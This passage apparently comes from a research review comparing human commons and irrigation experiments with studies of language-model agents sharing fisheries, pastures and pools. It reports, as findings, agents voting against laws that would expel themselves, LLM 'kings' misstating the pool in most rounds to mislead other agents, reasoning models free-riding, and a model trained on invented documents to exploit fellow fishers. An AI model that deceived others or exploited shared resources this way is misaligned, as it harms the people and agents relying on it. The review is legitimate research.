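Laws seemed to help overall when there was enough fish for everyone. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups avoided starvation in four of five runs with laws and in none without them, while Mistral Small 4's did so in one with laws and three without. The overall gain is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. The laws also did not make overfishing much rarer. Groups took more than the sustainable amount in about a fifth of rounds with or without them.

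Rehm supplied much of the institution. The program recorded every catch accurately and took back any amount above a legal limit, at a rate the agents could change, so no agent had to watch its neighbours or pay to punish them. Laws could set catch limits and penalties, move savings, use a shared treasury or expel members. Of 2,171 proposals across the three lakes, 47% were catch limits and 30% were forms of welfare. The agents also wrote progressive taxes. These choices show which of the available tools the agents preferred, but they are weaker evidence of what institutions agents would invent without a list.

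### Votes on who may stay

In the poorest lake, the agents faced a boundary problem because a catch of 28 tons can feed four agents but not five. Without savings, the group must shrink or let somebody starve. Agents proposed 147 laws that could expel members and passed five. Many of the proposals would have expelled more agents than necessary. Of the 118 proposals whose preview named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have removed at least two, and only one of those 91 passed.

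Support for a removal law depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and varied when it would take effect. The law received 8% of votes when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, and 55% when the removal would happen only if the stock fell further, so that the preview named nobody. Most voters mentioned the possible removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

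A separate test examined something close to graduated sanctions. Rehm told some voters that expulsion required a recorded violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposed law provided. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points, but by only 10 points when voters learned that the expelled agent would not survive. These agents respected a procedure that their instructions described, but the test does not show that they would have created one.

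At the poorest lake, three changes raised the share of runs without starvation above 2.5%. With extended reasoning the share was 27.5%, but every successful group had expelled members. It was also 27.5% with a treasury of 100 tons, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five agents by sharing out the savings. When a single agent made the laws, the share was 15%, which was not significantly better than under majority rule. Four of the six successful runs with a single lawmaker used the same model, Qwen 3.5 122B.

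A vote may be less likely to help language-model agents than villagers. Users of a real commons know different things about the resource and can share that knowledge at a meeting. Rehm's agents were copies of one model and read the same figures, so a vote added little information. It also let the agents block laws that would have removed them.

### A pasture without a rule-making procedure

In *MASTOC-LLM*, Tuoti (2026) gave agents much less help. Three agents graze cows on a shared pasture and can add a cow, remove one or do nothing. The prompt describes the state of the pasture and what the others have done. Researchers can also let the agents remember recent rounds and send one another short messages. Tuoti wanted to see whether agents would develop monitoring, graduated sanctions and ways to revise their rules without being given a procedure for any of them.

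Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 32B produced four recurring patterns of collapse, including "Defection Cascade" and "Overshoot-Panic". The timing of collapse depended on memory, messages and the model's training. Tuoti's description does not report that any group developed the institutions he was looking for, but it gives no figures for the stock or the number of runs, so it is weak evidence that agents cannot develop them. The first release of *MASTOC-LLM* also gave agents no way to fine a neighbour or bind one to an agreement, although they could watch one another's herds and agree on rules in messages.

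### Principles that agents have not tested

| Principle | Gupta and colleagues | Rehm | Tuoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Built in | Built in, but agents could expel members | Built in |
| Local fit and fair shares | Agents wrote effort limits and a plan for contributions | Agents wrote catch limits, taxes and welfare | None reported |
| Collective choice | Vote built in | Vote built in | Messages only |
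| Monitoring | Full information built in | Full information built in | Information about others built in |
| Graduated sanctions | Fixed penalty built in, and agents chose the targets | Automatic penalty built in, at a rate agents could change | None reported |
| Settling disputes | No separate procedure | No separate procedure | No separate procedure |
| Recognised right to organise | Never challenged | Never challenged by an outside authority | Never challenged |
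| Nested layers | Single group | Single group | Single group |

None of the three studies tests nested layers of organisation, a procedure for settling disputes, or the right to organise in the face of an outside authority. They also leave out accountable monitors, the feature that best separated success from failure in the human cases. Their agents get free and accurate information about one another, so they don't need monitors, who might shirk or take bribes. A test of monitoring would hide the agents' catches from one another and let the group pay one of its members to inspect the others.

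The Colombian experiment has no counterpart in these studies either. Researchers could run one in GovSim by giving some groups a catch limit with rare inspections and others only a monthly discussion. If the limit made the agents fish more, that would resemble crowding out. If they obeyed it even though inspections were rare, outside rules would work more reliably for agents than they did for the Colombian villagers.

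## Irrigation and other resources with unequal access

The fishers in GovSim choose their catches simultaneously, so nobody gets to fish first, but farmers on a canal have unequal access. Those nearest the river, the head-enders, can fill their fields before any water reaches the tail-enders at the far end. But canals silt up and floods damage the headworks, and the head-enders may need the tail-enders' labour for repairs. Tail-enders who get no water have little reason to help. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) argue that bargaining between the two sides can leave everyone better off.

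### How much the first farmer can take

Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, turned this situation into a game. Five players, in positions A to E along a canal, each receive 10 tokens a round. Each privately decides how many to invest in the canal, and the total investment determines how much water flows. A then takes as much water as they like, B takes from what is left, and so on down to E. A unit of water is worth as much as a token, so

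income = 10 − own investment + water taken

A selfish E expects the others to leave no water and therefore invests nothing. The same reasoning applies to D, C and B. A cannot produce water alone because the first 10 tokens invested yield none. At the Nash equilibrium, nobody invests and the group earns 50 tokens, compared with 104 at the social optimum.

To see how much water A can take, suppose that each player invests either 6 tokens or nothing. If all five invest, there are 60 units of water. With equal shares, each player takes 12 units and earns 16 tokens. Now suppose that B, C and D still take 12 each but A takes 18. E gets the remaining 6 units, which just repays the investment. A earns 22 tokens and E earns 10, the same as E would earn without a canal.

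If A takes 19 units, E does better to stop investing. The table shows what happens if A keeps taking 19 units, the others take up to 12, and players stop investing after any round in which they earn less than 10 tokens.

| Round | Players investing | Water | A takes | B | C | D | E | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 | E |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 19 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 | D |
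| 3 | 3 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |

With the extra unit, A earns one more token in each of the first three rounds but at least 12 fewer in every later round. A's restraint alone may not save the canal, though. If A and B each take 18 units and C and D each take 12, nothing is left for E. But if B, C and D each settled for 6 units, A could take 36.

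### Villages in Colombia and Thailand

Janssen and colleagues ran the game with 120 people in six villages, three in each country, and with 40 students in Bogotá and Bangkok. Players kept their positions for ten rounds. They could not talk, and they learned only the group's total investment and how much water remained when their turn came.

They earned an average of 14.4 tokens a round, which is 41% of the possible gain over investing nothing. People who could not talk gained only 13–15% in the grid game, so unequal access does not necessarily lead to a worse result, though the two games differ in many other ways.

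Players in every position invested about the same amount, but those at the head of the canal took the most water. On average, players in position E got back less than they put in. Janssen and colleagues compare the upstream players to Mancur Olson's "stationary bandits", rulers who take more than their share but leave enough for people to keep producing.

The group invested an average of 22.6 tokens in the next round when A took 20% of the water or less, and 17.7 when A took half or more. The difference matters because 21 to 25 tokens produce 40 units of water, while 16 to 20 produce only 20. Janssen and colleagues conclude that unequal shares reduce investment, which makes the next round's shares more unequal.

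The evidence for this cycle is weaker in the first ten rounds than in the second ten. Groups that invest little have little water, and A tends to take a larger share when there is less water, so some of the five-token gap could come from groups that were already investing less. When the regression controls for the previous round's investment, unequal water shares are significantly linked to later investment only in the second ten rounds.

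People who trusted others in their community invested more in the first round, but living in an irrigation village made no significant difference. Villagers at the end of the canal left 27% of the water they could have taken, while students in that position took all of it. Some villagers said they did so because there are always people further downstream, or because trees and birds might need the water.

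After ten rounds, each group voted for one of three rules. Twenty-two of the 32 groups chose to rotate the order of access, seven chose equal quotas with occasional inspections, and three chose a random order each round. The rules made earnings more equal over the next ten rounds, but the average fell to 13.3 tokens. Most of the drop came from groups that rotated. Players in those groups invested more when they went first, then took most of the water, and invested less when they were later in the order. No group continued without a new rule, so the experiment cannot show how much investment would have fallen anyway.

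*A multimethod approach to study the governance of social-ecological systems* (Janssen, Bousquet and Ostrom, 2011) adds that the three options may not have suited local conditions. When researchers returned a year later and asked villagers to redesign the game, those in the irrigation villages focused on sharing water and ignored canal maintenance, which larger organisations handled.

### When the water supply or the canal is unreliable

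Farmers also have to cope with droughts and floods. In *Environmental variability and collective action*, Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012) tested 21 groups of five Arizona State University students, who could chat for 40 seconds before each round. The canal's condition fell by 25 points every round, and each token invested restored one point. Players then had 50 seconds to open and close their gates. There was enough water for each player to earn 15 tokens from a crop, but if upstream players A and B took all they could use, downstream players D and E would harvest nothing.

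Conditions were stable for ten rounds. In the next ten, either the damage to the canal or the water supply varied. The last two columns show how much of the gap between the selfish prediction and the social optimum the groups closed, calculated from Anderies and colleagues' benchmarks.

| What varied in rounds 11–20 | Group earnings per round, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Share of possible gain, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
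|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal damage, 15–35 points | 75.0 | 80.2 | 43% | 43% |
| Canal damage, 10–80 points | 77.2 | 70.7 | 49% | 17% |
| Water supply, 25–35 units a second | 77.2 | 73.9 | 49% | 41% |
| Water supply, 20–40 units a second | 79.1 | 69.9 | 54% | 31% |

Earnings fell significantly in both of the conditions that had large swings. Earnings rose when canal damage was mild, but so did the earnings predicted for selfish players, so those groups did not become more cooperative.

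Players D and E invested less and earned less than the others. Groups that shared the harvest unequally in the stable rounds earned less in those rounds and also in the later rounds, when conditions varied. The result for the later rounds comes from a regression with ten explanatory variables and only 21 groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Two groups with mildly varying water show how fairness could matter. In the most successful group, players invested 5 tokens each and agreed that those downstream should also earn something. In the least successful, player D never invested and was content to use no water, while player E complained about getting none and sometimes stopped investing. The canal failed in round 14, and the group never restored it. Another group's canal failed because its members, who had scored only 27% on a quiz about how the game worked, decided that investing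 nothing would earn them the most.

### Talk and outside rules

*The effects of rules and communication in a behavioral irrigation experiment* (Otto and Wechsung, 2014) reports a similar game played in the Haihe River Basin in northern China. It compares the effects of water-sharing rules and communication. The players were farmers, students and water administrators, and the administrators might impose such rules in practice.

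*Effects of Rules in Irrigation Systems* (Pham, Otto and Zikos, 2014) covers experiments with 36 groups of farmers and students in China, India and Vietnam. Rules set by the experimenters made revenue more equal but seemed to reduce investment and total revenue. Letting players talk and make their own rules appeared to equalise revenue more than the experimenters' rules did.

*Advancing the understanding of behavior in social-ecological systems* (Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy, 2015) describes an experiment by Javaid and Falk in Pakistan. Farmers cooperated more when everyone could see what each user took, but external sanctions made groups less efficient. Similarly, in the Colombian firewood experiment, a weakly enforced outside rule did worse than communication.

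### Canals in Nepal

In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom cites studies by Tang and Lam, which both found that large government irrigation systems tend to perform less well than smaller ones that farmers manage. Lam's evidence comes from Nepal. These findings count against the historian Karl Wittfogel's 1957 argument that large irrigation systems need central control.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of management, because the government systems were also larger. But the five-player game suggests that an agency could do harm by maintaining the canal itself, since head-enders would no longer need the tail-enders' labour and would lose a reason to leave them water.

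*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) describes farming communities in Nepal that rotate access to water by season, crop, farmer or day of the week. Some pay monitors a fixed fee or part of the harvest, and others let them keep the fines. In one arrangement the paper models, farmers take turns as monitor and receive the right to water a field at the end of the canal. That field gets enough water only if everyone upstream obeys the rules, so a monitor who neglects the job loses the reward.

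### Language-model farmers on a simulated river

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya in Central Asia. A language model played each farmer and chose how many fields to irrigate each year. Upstream households had first access to the water, while downstream households had first access to the fish in the lake at the river's end. Irrigation harmed the farmers downstream, and it also harmed the fish by reducing the flow into the lake.

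Shi and colleagues ran the simulation for 100 simulated years with DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B, telling the farmers to be selfish, altruistic or balanced. In all nine combinations of model and instruction, at least one household ended in debt while another was well off. Instructions to be altruistic reduced the worst debt with every model. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, the poorest household ended at −1,204 instead of −7,133.

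In another version, a standard equilibrium solver chose the number of fields, and a tax made irrigation less profitable. Every household prospered, with final budgets between 4,042 and 4,620. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing payoffs works better than instructing models to behave well. But they never tested the tax on the language-model farmers, so their comparison changes both the decision-maker and the incentive.

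The simulation used real river-flow data but had no human players. It also left out downstream farmers' main source of bargaining power on a canal, which is that upstream farmers need their help to maintain it.

### Kings and peasants

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people in 2011. Four players share a pool of $120, and each can take up to $30. A player earns a third of a dollar for each dollar they take, and every player earns a quarter for each dollar left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earns the taker an extra 25 cents but lowers the group's total earnings by $2.

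In the "boss" version, one player chooses last, after seeing what the other three have taken. A "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. On a canal, by contrast, the player with the most power goes first. People played once, whereas Borah's agents played up to 12 rounds and could not talk. The remaining pool doubled after each round, up to the $120 limit. The table shows the share of five runs that lasted all 12 rounds. In the last column, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and can lie about it.

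| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five other models brought the total to eleven. One of them, Gemini-3.1-Flash, matched GPT-4o's perfect record with a king. Across the six models in the table, kings misstated the pool in 94% of rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels hardly changed the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the familiar roles alone don't explain how those two models behaved.

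Borah compared the first round of each agent run with 19 human groups. He describes the peasants' figures as the total left in the pool, but human kings took more than that total. The figures make sense if they are the amount each peasant left from a $30 share, and the comparison below uses that interpretation.

| Players | Pool when the king chose | King took | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $70 | $18.16 | 26% |
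| GPT-4o | $84 | $17.40 | 21% |
| o3 | $61 | $12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $25.80 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $28.80 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $75 | $60.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $72.60 | 96% |

GPT-4o looks about as restrained as people, but it had a stronger reason to hold back. Human kings left most of the pool even though they would never draw from it again, whereas an agent that emptied the pool lost eleven more rounds of income. GPT-4o-mini's groups earned $42 in total, compared with $953 for GPT-4o's, so the greedy kings also reduced their own earnings.

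### Human findings without an agent counterpart

No agent study appears to have tested the central feature of the irrigation experiments, in which users first build or maintain the resource and then take from it in order. We therefore don't know whether downstream agents would invest less when the first user takes half the water, as people seem to. No one has tested whether rotating access would lower agents' investment, whether communication would lead to fairer shares, or whether a group that shares unequally would cope worse with a damaged canal.

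Some newer designs give agents unequal information or influence instead. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elect a leader, and only the leader sees how much each agent harvested. *Who Speaks for the Water?* (2026) simulates water users in Chile's Longaví River basin whose arguments carry different weight.

Unequal wealth can also affect how much people contribute. Sreedhar and colleagues describe a human public goods experiment in which players received $20, $50 or $80. The richest contributed much less than they did when everyone had the same amount, while the others' contributions did not change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes games in which a model starts richer or poorer than its scripted partner, but we cannot learn from such pairs how a whole group responds to inequality.

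Borah also left out half of the 2011 experiment. In that half, each person began with $30 of their own and chose how much to put into the pool. The possible payoffs were the same, yet human kings took an average of 63 cents, compared with $18.16 when the pool belonged to everyone from the start. Nobody has tested whether language-model kings would also take less when the pool came from other people's contributions.

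## Why some models conserve and others free-ride

When each played a king with the same power over a shared pool, GPT-4o took about a fifth of it in the first round, while GPT-4o-mini took nearly all of it. Possible reasons for such differences are that some models better predict what will happen to the shared resource, that some reason at length before choosing, and that training has made some more inclined to cooperate.

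### Foresight and the safe catch

The correlation between GovSim's skill tests and survival is only weak evidence that foresight helps agents conserve fish. In a more direct test, Piatti and colleagues kept the model the same but added a sentence to each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F appears to be each fisher's sustainable share, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. The added sentence draws on universalization, a principle from moral philosophy that judges an action by what would happen if everyone did the same.

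Across the lake, the pasture and the river, the sentence lengthened survival by an average of four months and raised each agent's total harvest by 29 units. These averages leave out two cases that already lasted the full year. The table shows average months survived without and with the sentence.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
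| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 → 12 | 2 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |

(Piatti and colleagues label one of these rows GPT-4, but its starting figures are those of GPT-4-turbo.)

The sentence helped models with different weaknesses. Claude 3 Haiku found the sustainable catch in only 9% of the fishery problems, even when the problem stated that everyone would take the same amount. Llama-3-70B could find it but rarely acted on it. With the sentence, both models kept the fishery going all year. A model can therefore fail because it cannot work out the limit or because it does not do so unprompted.

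The sentence contains a number as well as a moral principle, and the number seems to matter more. GPT-4o's groups kept the fish stock from collapsing even without the sentence, but each fisher's monthly catch rose from just under 6 tons to about 9.8 when it was added. A figure for the safe catch could lead a cautious fisher to catch more, while a reminder of what happens when everyone is greedy should not.

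Later studies found similar results. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested recent small models, found that prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones, and concluded that most of the improvement came from the number. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the prompt only implied it. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, large models sustained the resource with or without the sentence, but smaller ones failed without it.

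These results support the foresight explanation for many of the failures of 2024, but they do not show whether the agents understood the limit or just obeyed it. A prompt with a false limit, such as 12 tons, would help distinguish the two, because an agent that checked the arithmetic would catch less than that. Foresight also cannot explain much about behavior in a one-round public goods game, which has no future stock.

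### Reasoning and free-riding

In public goods games, models that reason at length have often given less than models that don't. o1-mini's contributions, for example, fell to zero. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared the two kinds of model in four model families. Each model was one of four players with 100 points and could keep them all or put them all into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally, for a marginal return of 0.5. Models chose once per game, and Li and Shirado repeated the test 100 times. The table also includes a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can keep 100 points or give the other player 200.

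| Models without / with reasoning | Gave in the public goods game | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% |

In every family, models gave less with reasoning than without it, but the difference varied greatly. Claude with extended thinking still gave far more often than DeepSeek-V3 did without reasoning, so reasoning cannot be the only cause.

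The pairs may differ in other ways. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, and Li and Shirado assume that the two share training data and methods. To hold the model constant, they made GPT-4o write out its reasoning before it chose. With five or six steps, its rate of giving dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut giving by more than half.

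This is stronger evidence that reasoning itself matters, but the instructions may have contributed. GPT-4o generated its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The original prompt gave no such goal. A request to reconsider may also imply that the first answer was wrong, and since 96% of first answers were to give, changing the answer nearly always meant keeping the points.

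Li and Shirado then had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures seem to be the group's gain over keeping everything, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. GPT-4o gave less over the rounds and o1 gave more, but in groups with two of each, the overall rate of giving still fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

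People may show a similar pattern. The paper takes its title from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate. Researchers still debate whether this means that people are generous by intuition and selfish on reflection.

In GovSim, however, reasoning seems to help. van Erven and colleagues found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model R1, could sustain the resource. R1 itself did best in Gupta and colleagues' rich lake, where agents voted on fishing policies.

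### When a selfish fisher should hold back

Both results make sense if reasoning models are better at working out what serves their own interests. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, where 100 points in the pot return only 50 to the giver, a selfish player who calculates correctly gives nothing. If the other players' contributions don't depend on what this player does, giving nothing also earns the player the most in every later round, however long the game lasts.

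Fish left in the lake breed, so a selfish fisher has to compare one large catch with many smaller ones. Suppose *n* fishers share GovSim's full lake, and all the others take their sustainable share of 50/*n* tons. A fisher who does the same gets 50/*n* tons every month. One who empties the lake gets 50 + 50/*n* tons once and nothing afterwards. If each month has a probability δ of being followed by another, the restrained fisher can expect 1/(1 − δ) months of fishing in total. Restraint pays at least as well as emptying the lake when

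(50/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 50/n

which simplifies to

1/(1 − δ) ≥ n + 1

In other words, the fisher must expect at least one more month of fishing than there are fishers.

| Fishers | Sustainable share per month (tons) | Catch from emptying the lake (tons) | Expected months needed | Chance of another month needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 11 | 91% |
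| 64 | 0.8 | 50.8 | 65 | 98.5% |

Taking slightly too much isn't worthwhile at these odds either. If the others keep to their shares, each extra ton taken now leaves two fewer tons to catch next month.

Nobody has to punish the greedy fisher for this to work, because a fisher who empties the lake also loses all future catches. But each fisher has to trust the others not to empty it. Suppose the game could go on forever, but each of the other four fishers has a 5% chance of emptying the lake in any month. The lake then has only an 81% chance of surviving each month, even if the fifth fisher holds back. Restraint is worth about 54 tons to that fisher, while emptying the lake at once is worth about 55, after allowing for the chance that somebody else tries to empty it in the same month. With more fishers, an even smaller chance of each one emptying the lake would make restraint the worse choice.

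Knowing which month is the last also changes the answer. If the other four take 10 tons each in all twelve months, a selfish fisher should take 10 tons for eleven months and 60 in the twelfth, for a total of 170. But if the others also plan to empty the lake in month 12, the fifth fisher can expect only 20 tons that month, and does better to take 60 in month 11 than 10 in month 11 and 20 in month 12. If the others foresee this too, the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, and the fishers empty the lake in month one.

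Agents in GovSim do not know which month will be the last, so this calculation favours restraint there, while in Li and Shirado's one-round game it favours keeping everything. A model that calculates better could therefore look public-spirited in GovSim and greedy in the one-round game.

Still, the GovSim results may owe more to arithmetic than to long-term planning, since reasoning models are also better at calculating the sustainable catch. Reasoning models also don't always conserve. In Borah's shared pool, for example, groups of equals failed more often with o4-mini than with GPT-4o. A cleaner test would run one model in the lake with reasoning on and off, and tell half the groups in each condition which month is the last. If calculation is the cause, reasoning should increase conservation when the groups don't know the last month and reduce it when they do.

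### The same selfish goal under different rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test, though their games had no regrowing stock. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game called the traveler's dilemma. They then changed the rules so that cooperating could benefit a selfish player.

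In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In another, players could delegate their decision to a mediator with a publicly known plan, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated. In a third, they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did. The table shows payoffs, scaled so that 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

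| Rules | Average of six models | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 13% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | 59% | 65% | 63% |
| Mediator | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| Contracts | 80% | 114% | 106% |

(A player can score above 100% if a contract transfers points from the others.)

In the single round, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, with or without extended reasoning. Under the new rules, the same models cooperated much more, and they explained their choices mostly in terms of their own payoffs and equilibrium play. This supports the idea that calculation can lead to either cooperation or defection. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with and without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning matters less once the prompt states a goal.

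GPT-4o's results show how much the prompt can matter. It gave 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game but free-rode about 80% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game, which had the same marginal return. Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points and to reason step by step, so either instruction could explain the difference.

Changing the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to cooperation between repeat partners in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, cooperating with a partner who would retaliate forever after one defection earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%. The result is therefore not evidence that the models weren't calculating. A chance of 30% would have been more revealing because it is below that threshold.

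Other results fit the calculation account less well. When players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record, scores reached only 23% to 32%. Cooperation in these games also tended to rise when another round became less likely, even though a selfish player would then have less reason to protect a reputation.

Competition between models also had opposite effects depending on whether the game was repeated. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. This switching lowered the average score from 7% to 2% in single-round games and raised it from 59% to 99% in repeated games.

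### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of developers. It covers 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

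Affonso's table pools these rates across ten games, although he sometimes describes them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. Another is a commons in which everyone gets nothing if the total harvest exceeds 70 of 100 units. The prisoner's dilemmas have only two players, and none of the ten games has a stock that regrows, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models would treat a lake shared by five players.

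Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows cooperation over the whole game, in the rounds after a partner had cooperated, and in the last two rounds.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
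| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, between 10% and 20% of people typically cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more often than that, and the Gemini 3 models cooperated less often. Affonso also cites a human average of 37%, but that figure comes from prisoner's dilemmas played only once. It is a poor baseline for the models' overall cooperation rates because a player in a ten-round game can gain by encouraging a partner to cooperate.

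Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like the selfish fisher who waits until the last month to empty the lake. Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that it may instead be failing to reason backward from the last round in these games. Asking the model before the last round which choice would earn it more points could help distinguish these explanations.

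Cooperation also changed greatly between model generations, and the smaller models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. The larger models followed these trends less consistently. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. A company's newest model may therefore behave very differently from its previous one.

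Reasoning explains little of the variation in cooperation between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens found no clear effect of thinking variants among the 41 open models they tested.

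### How far the results point to training

Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation mainly to each company's training, because models with similar strategic skill cooperated at such different rates. That is plausible, but knowing only which company made a model is less predictive than he suggests. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. The averages for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all fell between 28% and 34%, and only Anthropic's, at 55%, was much higher.

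Part of Anthropic's lead may come from the choice of opponents. The 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and programs with fixed strategies. The nine stronger models, including four of Anthropic's six, played only the fixed programs, once per combination of game and program. When Claude Opus 4.6 responded to an earlier move, its partner had just cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

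If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each as before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. Opus cooperated 68% of the time, so this adjustment removes nearly half the gap. It may remove too much, since some of the programs return cooperation and Opus may have led them to cooperate more by cooperating itself.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games, whose sample prompt lists the payoffs but gives no goal. When Tewolde and colleagues told the same model to maximise its own points in a single round, it almost always defected. The two studies differ in other ways, but Huynh and colleagues saw a similar change when they added a selfish goal to the collective-risk game. Training may therefore matter most when the prompt doesn't give the model a goal.

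Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o may give when it answers immediately because developers use human feedback to make models considerate. They also suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive tendency from programs built to win at poker, though this link is speculative. A simpler possibility is that developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with one correct answer, and the textbook answer to a one-round public goods game is to give nothing. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that training on text written by reasoning models is why newer models without extended reasoning also defect.

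Comparing released models cannot show why some conserve and others free-ride, because companies change the data, the size of the model and several stages of training at once. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson trained Qwen3-32B on invented documents and made it exploit its fellow fishers. Their experiment shows that training can change how a model treats a commons, but not which part of ordinary commercial training does so. Teo's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models comes closer, but he had to give the two kinds different prompts.

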